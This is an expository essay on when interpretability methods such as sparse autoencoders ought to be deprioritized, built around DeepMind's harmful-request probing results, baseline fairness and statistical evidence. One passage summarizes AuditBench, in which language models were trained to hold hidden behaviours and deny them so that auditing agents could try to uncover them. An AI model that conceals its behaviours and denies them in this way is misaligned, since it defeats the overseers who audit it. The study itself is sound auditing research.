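# When an alignment method should be deprioritized, and when dropping it is an overcorrection

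## What can follow when an alignment method does badly

An alignment method is a technique for making AI systems safer or easier to understand. When one does badly in tests, researchers can repair it, claim less for it, put less work into it or drop it, and they often disagree about which of these the evidence supports. One dispute concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool for breaking a language model's internal activity into parts that people can name. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", after their SAEs did worse than a much simpler technique at spotting harmful requests. They added that they did not think SAEs were useless and would keep them in their toolkit. The interpretability researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso later wrote in *The Sparse Autoencoders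 bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that people now told him SAEs don't work, which he called an overcorrection.

The two positions are compatible in principle, because the DeepMind team was deciding where to put its own effort, while Garriga-Alonso objected to a belief about the method that had spread well beyond the team. He blurs this difference a little by describing the team as "stopping work" on sparse autoencoders, which is stronger than anything the team wrote.

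### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, often thousands, called activations. Together they form a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream.

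*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines neurons as the hidden units of a model's MLP layers, the blocks that process each token's vector separately. A neuron computes one number. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes the neuron as adding that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream. Neurons are an obvious place to look for concepts because they already exist and need no extra training, but many of them seem to respond to unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The best-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

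The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread across several neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons might represent three concepts. Concept A raises only neuron 1, and concept B raises only neuron 2. Each unit of concept C raises neuron 1 by 0.6 and neuron 2 by 0.8. Neuron 1 therefore responds to both A and C, and someone watching it alone cannot tell which is present. The network can tolerate this overlap as long as the concepts seldom occur together.

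Superposition is still a contested hypothesis. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that most neurons are legible, and that he and others had misread the early evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped to find.

### Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering

If superposition is right, someone who wants to read the concepts must first unmix them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train for this purpose on the activations of the first. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe its two halves. An encoder turns an activation vector *z* into a much longer list *h(z)*, in which most entries should be zero. A decoder turns that list back into an approximate copy of *z*, written *ẑ*. Each entry of the long list is a latent, and each latent has its own direction in the decoder's dictionary. Training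 adjusts both halves to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L(z) = ‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h(z)‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the copy. The second is the sum of the sizes of the latents' activations, weighted by α.

In the earlier example of a two-neuron layer, let the dictionary have three latents that point along A, B and C, and let neuron 1 be at 3.1 and neuron 2 at 3.9 for some token. A at 3.1 and B at 3.9 together copy this vector exactly, with an error of 0 and a latent sum of 7. C alone at 5 gives 3.0 and 4.0, with an error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and a sum of 5. When α is 0.1, the pair has a loss of 0.70 and C alone has a loss of 0.52, so training favours C. When α is 0.001, the losses are 0.007 and 0.025, so training favours the exact copy. When α is 10, the best solution leaves every latent off, which gives a loss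 of 24.82 and discards all the information. Real dictionaries are far bigger, and Smith and colleagues trained some with about 131,000 latents.

A sparse autoencoder can achieve a low loss and still be of little use, because the loss doesn't measure whether its latents are meaningful. Researchers hope that the few active latents will correspond to concepts, but nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check them against.

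A linear probe is simpler than a sparse autoencoder. A researcher records the model's activations on examples with and without some property, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fits a weighted sum of those activations that separates the two sets. The probe detects only the property its labels define. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it may find something nobody thought to look for, which is much of the case for keeping it.

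Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. The direction can come from a latent, a neuron, or the difference between the model's activations on two prompts. In the Golden Gate Claude demonstration, Anthropic turned up one sparse autoencoder latent, and the model talked constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge.

Researchers can judge a sparse autoencoder by comparing it with a baseline, which is a simpler or established method such as a probe or a simple steering vector. The fairest comparisons use a downstream task, which people can state and score without mentioning the method under test, such as detecting harmful requests rather than reconstructing activations with few latents. An out-of-distribution test goes further by using data of a different kind from the training data, such as new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a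 model's refusals.

### Approach, method and implementation

Each test of sparse autoencoders is a test of one implementation, with one architecture of one size, trained on one body of text and attached to one layer of one model. Shu and colleagues list thirteen variants of the basic design. Some change how the encoder limits the number of active latents (TopK keeps only the *k* most active), and others change the training. The method is the procedure that all of these share, which is to train a large dictionary that rebuilds activations from a few active items. The approach is more general. It is to find the concepts that a model uses, and it also includes reading neurons directly, without a sparse autoencoder.

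How broadly to define the method being criticized is partly a matter of choice. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats sparse autoencoders as one member of a family called sparse dictionary learning, and a critic may criticize sparse autoencoders alone or the whole family. Smith and colleagues criticized the family. They doubted that sparse autoencoders or related techniques, such as crosscoders (which learn one dictionary for several models), would transform interpretability soon. Yet they kept the broader approach and still regarded interpreting the concepts in a model's activations as a crucial problem.

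### Four responses to a bad result

A researcher who repairs the implementation is betting that the method can do better than this version did, and that finding out is worth at least as much effort as before. The researcher can check this by running the new version on the same test. When Smith and colleagues got disappointing results, they suspected that their training text contained too little real chat and retrained on conversations, which helped but didn't close the gap. The danger is that there is always another repair to try, such as a new architecture, and a team that blames the implementation after every failure will never learn anything about the method itself.

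Others keep the method but narrow what they claim for it, and move their effort to the jobs that remain. In an exchange that Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, copied to the Alignment Forum, a member of the DeepMind team listed the early hopes for sparse autoencoders: to find things nobody knew to look for, to represent them crisply, and ideally to break a model's activity down completely. The team believed it had tested the last two. The hope of finding the unexpected "remains promising but is a weaker claim alone", the team member wrote. Marks disagreed that the experiments had tested the other two hopes. People can only narrow a claim sensibly if they agree on which part of it failed. They also have no reason yet to believe the narrower claim if it is merely the part that the failed test didn't cover, so it needs a test of its own.

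Deprioritizing a method means judging that the next month of work will yield more on something else, which can be true even if the method works and is still improving. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team explained that it had deprioritized a technique because its uses did not seem large enough to justify what the field was investing. A team can also make this judgement without a bad result. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported that Anthropic's team had shifted away from its long-term programme of breaking models into components, partly because of the growing need for present-day safety work. Because the judgement is comparative, it can become outdated if the alternatives disappoint, even when there is no news about the method itself.

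The most extreme response is to abandon the method, which means no longer developing it and usually no longer using or maintaining it. Abandoning a method implies that further work on it is worth less than even the small effort of maintaining it. According to Garriga-Alonso, a group led by Lee Sharkey gave up on sparse autoencoders because it came to a different theoretical view of what concepts in these models are, and turned to decomposing a model's weights (its learned parameters) instead of its activations. A theoretical objection like this can justify abandonment in a way that one poor score cannot, because it applies to every version of the method, including those nobody has built.

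A team can give several of these responses at once. In a 2025 announcement, a DeepMind team narrowed its claim for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to uses such as debugging datasets, deprioritized its own work on them, and encouraged other researchers to try to repair them. Whether DeepMind "gave up on SAEs" depends on which of these responses is meant.

### Staying too long and leaving too early

A team stays with a method too long when it puts more work into it than the evidence and the alternatives support. It overcorrects, or leaves too early, when it cuts that work below the level they support. Both errors are matters of degree. If thirty people work on a method that merits five, cutting the number to five is a correction, but cutting it to none is an overcorrection, even though some reduction was right.

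Each decision should be judged by what the team knew when it made the decision and what it could have found out with little effort. Later events are a poor substitute. If a field drops ten methods, each with a one-in-ten chance of proving valuable if work continued, and each with a better use for the same people, every one of those decisions may be sound. But if outsiders carry on with all ten, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰, if the outcomes are independent), so one success wouldn't show that the field gave up too soon. Five or more successes would happen only about once in six hundred times at those odds, so it would be more likely that the field had judged the odds badly. A method's revival also counts against the original decision if the team could easily have found the evidence or fix behind it at the time.

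Results on sparse autoencoders since 2025 have been mixed. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features. Garg and co-authors (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two large embedding models, which turn text into vectors. They found that larger dictionaries kept many of the features in smaller ones, contrary to the common view that such features are unstable. Both results matter to anyone deciding today whether to work on the method, but they can't show whether the DeepMind team's 2025 decision was right, because the team didn't have them at the time.

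The same standard applies to the years of enthusiasm. Google DeepMind's team wrote that in hindsight it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by using reconstruction and sparsity to measure progress instead of tasks. This criticism is fair only if suitable tasks and baselines existed then, and linear probes certainly did.

Dropping a method too early is harder to detect than keeping it too long. Keeping it leaves a record of spending and weak results that anyone can criticize, but nobody can record the successes a dropped method would have had. Suppose a method succeeds on half of the tasks worth attempting, and a team tries it on three. There is a one in eight chance that it succeeds on all three. The team will then be too optimistic at first, but failures on later tasks will lower its estimate towards the true rate. There is also a one in eight chance that the method fails on all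 three and the team drops it. The estimate then stays at zero, and the team has no reason to suspect a mistake because it has stopped the work that could have exposed one.

How much a field stops learning about a method depends on how many groups drop it. A team that deprioritizes a method can still learn from the groups that continue, unless every other group has dropped it too. Work on sparse autoencoders never stopped entirely. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described them as a valuable tool and presented a new variant. Smith and colleagues said they could imagine returning to sparse autoencoders if they found an especially important and tractable direction, or if there were significant progress on the method's core problems. Because they have moved to other work, that progress would mostly have to come from other people.

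## How far a negative result reaches

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported an experiment that tested one use of SAEs, on one model, against one main alternative. A negative result like this establishes only that one version of a method did worse than one baseline on one task, by one measure and for one purpose. The wider conclusions people usually want to draw, such as that the method is bad at classification or that nobody should bother with it, may be right, but each depends on an assumption that the experiment didn't test.

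### The harmful-intent experiment

The team wanted a task that mattered to people outside interpretability, could be scored objectively, and might give SAEs an advantage. It chose detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google language model. A request counted as harmful if the user asked for something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

The team predicted that sparse probes wouldn't beat linear probes on familiar kinds of prompt but might beat them on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe draws on every activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as punctuation. A sparse probe uses only a few SAE latents. If harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and the latents match those concepts, a sparse probe should find them and have little room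 left to fit accidental differences.

The team used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kinds, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples from different collections. It also wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks and rewrote others as harmless tasks that still contained the alarming text. It used four jailbreaks and two of these rewrites in training, and kept two more of each for the out-of-distribution set.

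The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

A probe using a single latent did much worse and couldn't fit even the training examples. About five latents closed most of the gap, and with about 20 the sparse probe handled familiar kinds of prompt almost perfectly. But on unfamiliar prompts it lost more accuracy than the linear probe, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Finetuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

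Using too few latents was only part of the problem. The SAE had apparently also lost information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. The team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation vector, which draws on every active latent. On familiar prompts, these probes scored only about 0.002 below probes on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, they scored 0.048 below, or 0.039 after finetuning.

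SAEs did help the team clean its data. In an early version of the training set, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The team found that only the harmless examples included questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team removed formatting differences like this before training its final probes, so SAEs probably contributed to the success of the linear probe that outperformed them. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that this tilted the comparison slightly against SAEs. They also thought they could have found the problem by simpler means, as Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) had done with similar flaws in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*.

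### Other tasks and other kinds of change

Even for detecting harmful requests, the result may depend on the details of the setup. Smith and colleagues noted that a team at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse. That team used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is scattered. Using the highest activation did little for the DeepMind team, perhaps because Gemma's activations at the token that ends the user's turn already contained the relevant information.

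"Out of distribution" also covers several kinds of change. The DeepMind test changed the sources of the prompts and the wrapping around them. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied new combinations of familiar concepts. For example, the training data might pair concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, and the test would pair 1 with 3. Linear probes can fail here too, because when a model represents many concepts in fewer dimensions, a boundary that is linear in the concepts can become nonlinear in the activations. A probe that fits the training combinations perfectly can then be wrong about the new ones.

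In their example, a model has a million possible concepts, with 100 active at once. A suitable nonlinear procedure can recover them from about 920 dimensions, but a linear one needs about 20,000. A typical language model has about 4,096. SAEs are nonlinear, but they also failed on the new combinations, mainly because of the dictionaries they had learned, according to Barin-Pacela and colleagues. Given the true dictionary, a nonlinear procedure recovered the concepts almost perfectly. So the linear probe's success on new jailbreaks is poor evidence that linear probes can handle every kind of new prompt, and the SAE's failure there is poor evidence that sparse methods in general cannot.

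According to *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), an SAE latent may correctly stay inactive on unfamiliar images and still be bad at detecting its own concept. A test made up mostly of unfamiliar images that lack the concept would make such a latent look robust.

### Known and unknown concepts

The largest extrapolation from a negative result is from one purpose to another. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that the well-known failures of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) all involve acting on known concepts, while the successes involve discovering unknown ones. To act on a known concept, a researcher names it in advance, such as harmful intent, and uses the SAE to detect it, steer towards it or remove it. In discovery, the concept is the answer, and "unknown" means only that the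 researcher couldn't have named that answer beforehand. For example, a researcher who understands surprise may not know that it predicts which headlines people click.

They give two reasons to expect SAEs to perform differently in detection and discovery. For detection, a researcher who has labelled examples can train a classifier on the original activations, which contain more information than an SAE's reconstruction of them. Errors also matter less in discovery, where an unreliable latent wastes some of the researcher's time, than in detection, where it gives wrong answers. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protest attract readers, the researcher can check by labelling the headlines for protest, and no longer needs the latent after that.

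This is a plausible account of the results available when they wrote. But they drew the distinction after seeing those results, so the results can't confirm it. One of their two main successes was also by one of their own authors. A better test is whether the distinction predicts results that weren't used to draw it.

Image data give some support to Peng and colleagues' view on known concepts. *A Geometric View* reports that a linear classifier reached an F1 score of 0.998 on Imagenette, a small image dataset, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. The best combinations of latents from two kinds of SAE reached 0.897 and 0.752. The comparison is uneven because the classifier had a different amount of supervision.

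One exception is *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), which reports success at removing knowledge from a model, a task for which Peng and colleagues list an earlier failure. They acknowledge that positive results with known concepts are becoming more common, especially when cost matters, and say they don't mean to rule out such uses.

The best result for SAEs on unknown concepts comes from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), two of whom also co-wrote the DeepMind post. They ran documents through a language model and recorded which latents became active, giving each document a list of thousands of possible properties. Comparing these lists revealed bigger differences between sets of model responses than asking a language model to find them, for an eighth to a half of the cost. The SAE method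 also recovered odd correlations that they had planted in about a thousand texts, such as Croatian writing full of emojis. The language model found these unreliably, and its answers changed when the texts were shuffled.

Peng and colleagues cite this study as an example, so it isn't an independent test of their idea. The study also doesn't fit their distinction neatly, because the SAE method matched or beat its baselines at finding texts with a property the user had specified.

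Two studies from February 2026 are better tests, and neither is very encouraging. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) adapted the SAE method of Jiang and colleagues and compared it with an improved method that used only language models. Both methods looked for unexpected differences within three pairs of models, and their findings were about equally accurate and interesting. The SAE method tended to pick up small details. When a new version of Gemini used more tables, the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, while the language-model method reported more tables. In another pair, both methods found that one model had been trained to give risky financial advice, but only the language-model method detected that this model's replies averaged 68 tokens instead of 496.

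In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set an AI agent to investigate 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it. The agent was therefore searching for unknown behaviours. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which needed no access to the model's internals. SAEs gave "little benefit on any target model type".

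The SAEs in this study came from the same company, and read the same layer of the same base model, as those that had worked well for Jiang and colleagues. The difference in results therefore comes more from the task or the way people used the SAEs than from their basic quality. The agent may be partly responsible, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which produced good evidence didn't always help the agent, which sometimes ignored the evidence or drew no conclusion from it. Still, someone who needed a working audit in early 2026 had better options than SAEs.

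The distinction correctly predicts that SAEs will usually do worse than a classifier when good labels are available. It is much less reliable for predicting that SAEs will do better than other methods at discovery, which also depends on the competing method and on who interprets the results.

It may also divide the tasks in the wrong place. Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's value to finding problems nobody anticipated. He expected more from cases where people know what they're worried about but have no data that isolates it. In one of his experiments, a classifier relied on gender when it shouldn't have. He and his colleagues had no examples labelled for gender on which to train a probe, but they removed the relevant latents by hand. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, which Marks accepted as a sign that the task had been easier than he thought.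 A DeepMind researcher might also ask how often data that isolates the concern is impossible to collect. But if cases without such data are common, whether labels exist matters more than whether anyone can name the concept.

### What people hoped the method would do

The same result can reasonably change one person's mind a lot and another's very little if they had different hopes for the method. Marks realized during the discussion that many people had valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", which requires an exhaustive and highly accurate account of the concepts inside a model. He thought these people should probably revise their views substantially. He had always treated SAEs as a tool for "fancy clustering", which sorts activations into rough groups with some connection to the model's workings, and had expected much less of them.

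For example, losing information in reconstruction is a problem for a complete inventory of a model's concepts, which shouldn't lose what is needed to recognize a harmful request. A rough clustering will also lose some information, but it can still be a good way to notice that half a dataset consists of questions.

The failure of the sparse probes is harder to interpret. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not give sparse probes that generalize much better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. A commenter on the post added that the model may use a concept close to harmful intent but slightly different from the one the labels define. An SAE that found the model's concept exactly would then do worse than a probe that had learned the labels.

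In the exchange that Marks copied, a member of the DeepMind team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if probes can detect it and SAEs can't, whatever the reason. This seems right as an argument about whether to use SAEs as detectors, but it is weaker as an argument that SAEs have failed to find the concepts in the model.

### How much several losses should count

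Smith and colleagues based their decision on this experiment, failures in other studies, and a shortage of convincing successes. They called the experiment's results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". The strength of the combined evidence depends on how surprising each failure would be if the method were good, and on whether the failures are independent.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a method is broadly useful. Even a broadly useful method loses a given test 60% of the time, because many tasks don't suit it and some baselines are very strong. A method that isn't broadly useful loses 95% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they allow a calculation. After one loss, the chance that the method is broadly useful is

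(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.39

so belief falls from 50% to about 39%. For four independent losses, 0.6⁴ replaces 0.6 and 0.95⁴ replaces 0.95, and belief falls to about 14%. No single loss is decisive, but four together are strong evidence.

Now suppose that all four tests use the same SAE dictionary, and there is a 50% chance that the dictionary is so badly flawed that any method would lose every test. If the dictionary is sound, a broadly useful method loses 20% of tests and any other method loses 90%. The chance of losing a single test is the same as before, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. But the chance of losing all four is now 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.50 for a broadly useful method and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.83 for any other. Belief that the method is broadly useful falls only to about 38%, so the last three losses add almost no evidence.

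By contrast, a single loss with a dictionary known to be sound would lower belief from 50% to 18%. After a few losses with the same dictionary, a researcher learns more by changing the dictionary than by testing it on another task.

The actual failures fell between these two cases, so together they were stronger evidence than one negative result but weaker than four independent ones. Besides its own experiment, the DeepMind team cited three outside papers with negative results on probing, unlearning and steering. The steering result came from *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which used DeepMind's public Gemma Scope SAEs, including ones for layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The DeepMind team had started from the same collection and probed the same layer. Two of the three outside papers also shared authors with the DeepMind post, and people who work together may well choose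 similar tasks and tools, even if every experiment is sound. But the tasks differed, and the DeepMind team still got a negative result after retraining its SAEs.

The calculation also shows why Marks was less impressed than others by the sparse probing result. If even a broadly useful method would lose a test 90% of the time, a loss lowers belief that the method is broadly useful only from 50% to 49%. A win was unlikely here because the linear probe had left almost no room for improvement. The DeepMind team member said that a score close to the probe's would have been good enough, and that the size of the gap counted against SAEs. According to the post, however, the team had become "a lot more confused" about whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, so the result should count for less than it seemed to when the team made its prediction.

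Successes can move belief much further than failures. With the original numbers, one win would raise belief from 50% to 89%, and one win after four independent losses would bring it back to about 56%. This supports the team's emphasis on the shortage of good successes. But how much a win should move belief depends on how many tasks people tried. A method that isn't broadly useful, and wins only 5% of tests, still has a 64% chance of winning at least one of 20 independent tests. If researchers publish the win and leave out the other 19 tests, readers will greatly overestimate the method.

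### When a test finds no difference

A test may end without a clear winner only because it was too small, though people often take such a result to mean that the methods are equally good. Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference is real.

Suppose one detector classifies 93% of prompts correctly and another classifies 90% correctly, and researchers test each on a separate set of 200 prompts. At the usual 5% significance threshold, they will detect the difference only about 19% of the time. With 3,850 prompts per detector, they will detect it more than 99% of the time.

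If the two detectors got the same score on 200 prompts each, the 95% confidence interval would still allow a difference of about 5.5 percentage points in either direction. To show that they are equal for practical purposes, the researchers would have to choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, say 2 points, and show that the whole interval falls within that limit. With 3,850 prompts each, the interval would extend about 1.2 points either way, which would be enough.

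This problem affects DeepMind's comparison of different ways to train SAEs on chat data, but not its main result, which did find a difference. Most of the training variations made no statistically significant difference, but Smith and colleagues said that their setup might be very noisy and that a larger dataset might reveal one, so they hadn't shown that the methods were equally good. More prompts might not have been enough, either, since some of the noise came from training the SAEs. To measure that noise, the team would have had to train each version several times.

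The near tie that Kempf and colleagues found also needs careful interpretation. They compared only three pairs of models. They also scored only the differences each method reported, so one method could have missed many more real differences than the other without losing points.

A large number of examples can also make a test seem broader than it is. The DeepMind team had 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts but only two new jailbreaks, so it had plenty of data on how the probes handle those two but very little on how they would handle a third. The team would have learned more about that from ten more jailbreaks than from another thousand prompts built on the same two.

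## What the comparison methods show

Even a test with plenty of varied data can mislead if it compares a method with the wrong baseline. A weak baseline makes an SAE look better than it is, while one that is suited to a different job, or that gets help the SAE doesn't, makes it look worse.

### What makes a comparison fair

Both methods in a comparison need the same amount of tuning, but researchers tend to work harder on the one they are developing than on the one they hope to beat. Suppose two methods both have a true AUROC of 0.90, and each measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01. A researcher who tries ten versions of one method, keeps the best test score and runs the other method once will see a false lead of about 0.015 on average. The usual protection is to give both methods ten tries, pick the best version of each on validation data, and score only those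 two on the test data.

Equal access is harder to define. Supplying thousands of labels removes the SAE's main advantage, which is that it needs none, but the probe can't be trained without them. A test with or without labels can be fair to someone who has the same access to labels in practice. Access to training data also matters, because an outside auditor who can't see the data can't use a baseline that searches it.

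The computing time per task depends on how often people reuse the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of theirs in about 12 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. That is a lot for a single classification task, but spread over 100 tasks it is about seven minutes each.

Neither a method's supporters nor its critics should choose a measure because it favours their side. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, did slightly worse than other architectures on existing proxy measures but much better on measures of how well an SAE separates one concept from another. Someone promoting or attacking Matryoshka SAEs could therefore pick the measure that supports their case. Testing on a downstream task makes this harder, though the choice of task can still favour one side.

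### Adding SAEs to a set of baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues (ICML 2025) made one of the most thorough comparisons. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about texts, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. Their main experiments used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at the last token of each text.

The five baselines tried on these activations were logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe), logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. Each had ten possible settings. The SAE probes were logistic regressions fitted to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

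They then asked whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the baselines. They called this the "quiver of arrows" test, with each method as an arrow. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, first without SAE probes in the set and then with them:

gain = AUROC(best of baselines and SAE probes) − AUROC(best of baselines alone)

Here "best" means the highest validation score, and both AUROCs come from the test data. The gain can be negative. If the best baseline scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87, the practitioner will choose the SAE probe and lose 0.02 in test AUROC.

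With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The team had expected little improvement here, because there is little for SAEs to add when a probe has plenty of training data. It expected SAEs to do better in four harder conditions.

| Condition | What the team changed | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
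|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Added to the five baselines | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples were "yes" | Added to the five baselines | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
| Covariate shift | Test texts altered in 8 datasets, for example by translation | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

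The validation data no longer resembled the test data, so validation scores were a poor guide to choosing a method. The team therefore compared single probes under label noise and covariate shift.

One latent illustrates the failure under covariate shift. It detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUROC of 0.99, but on French translations of those texts its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

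The comparison wasn't perfectly even. The baselines had five kinds of classifier and the SAE probes had one, although logistic regression was most often the best baseline. But using test scores to help choose the SAEs and the number of latents helped the SAEs a little.

Demian Till raised a more serious objection: the team had used the same layer for every task after finding that it worked best for the baselines. If the model represents a concept clearly at some other layer, an SAE probe limited to a few latents will perform badly, while an ordinary probe can combine many weak signals. Till proposed letting each method use a range of layers, but nobody in the exchange had run that test. A respondent conceded that the fixed layer somewhat favoured probes but doubted that it made a big difference.

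Till also doubted that even an ideal SAE would win, as Marks did about the DeepMind experiment. Some of the questions may depend on many features at once, or on something the model doesn't represent as a direction at any layer.

### Early gains that disappeared

The two lead researchers, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, had posted more favourable results a few months earlier. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team tried hard to find a strong baseline. "This was discouraging because we really wanted SAEs to win!" they wrote.

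On some very noisy datasets, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to do better than the other methods when the team compared the best test scores from each. But when the team had to choose a method using validation scores, it couldn't reliably tell when the SAE would do better, so the earlier results were probably luck.

Another apparent success involved a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, yet it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The team discovered a flaw in the dataset, where the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. The team first thought only an SAE could have revealed this. Then Neel Nanda, the project's senior author, suggested running the ordinary probe over a large collection of unrelated text, and the tokens it responded to most were also mostly punctuation.

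The last case concerned evidence scattered across a text. SAE probes that read only the final token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the team used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, the figure rose to 19.6%. But the baselines were still reading only the final token. The team therefore built a probe that could use all the tokens:

score = Σₜ wₜ(xₜ · v), with wₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

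Here *xₜ* is the activation vector at token *t*. Training finds a direction *v* for detecting the property and a direction *q* for weighting each token. With this baseline available, SAE probes won on only 8.7% of the 60 sampled datasets, or roughly five wins instead of twelve.

Anthropic's earlier finding of a slight advantage for SAEs may have had a similar cause. Its team gave the baseline the same treatment as the SAE, taking the highest value of each raw activation across the text. But single activations in the residual stream usually have no meaning of their own. For example, suppose a concept is present when the first of two activations is larger than the second. A text with tokens (3, 0) and (0, 3) then contains the concept at its first token, while a text with tokens (3, 3) and (0, 0) doesn't contain it. Taking the highest value of each activation gives (3, 3) for both texts, so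 the difference is lost. A latent that measures the first activation minus the second would preserve it, with a highest value of 3 for the first text and 0 for the second.

Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't confirm this explanation because they didn't have Anthropic's dataset. Anthropic used only that one dataset, and it might also have been one of the few on which SAEs really do perform better.

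### Baselines that remove the learning

Another kind of baseline keeps the method but removes what it is supposed to learn, or the parts that do the learning. If the score hardly changes, a high score is poor evidence that the method has learned anything important.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models, a public family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. To score a latent, they had a language model describe the texts that activated it and tested whether the description could be used to predict where the latent was active in other examples.

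In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random weights. They fell to near chance only when each word got a new random vector every time it appeared. A network with random weights still processes the same word in much the same way each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word that is easy to describe correctly, even though the network has learned nothing.

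The SAEs did find something different in the trained models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, this spread grew in the later layers, as one would expect if the latents there were more abstract. In the random models, most latents continued to respond to one or a few tokens. The usual scores did not capture this difference. Heap and colleagues explicitly did not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models, though an earlier version of their work had the more damning title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

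Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and made part of the SAE random. In one baseline, they froze the decoder, so that the latents' directions stayed random. In another, they froze the encoder's directions, which largely determine when each latent is active. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could change, but their cosine similarity to their random starting directions had to stay at 0.8 or more. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

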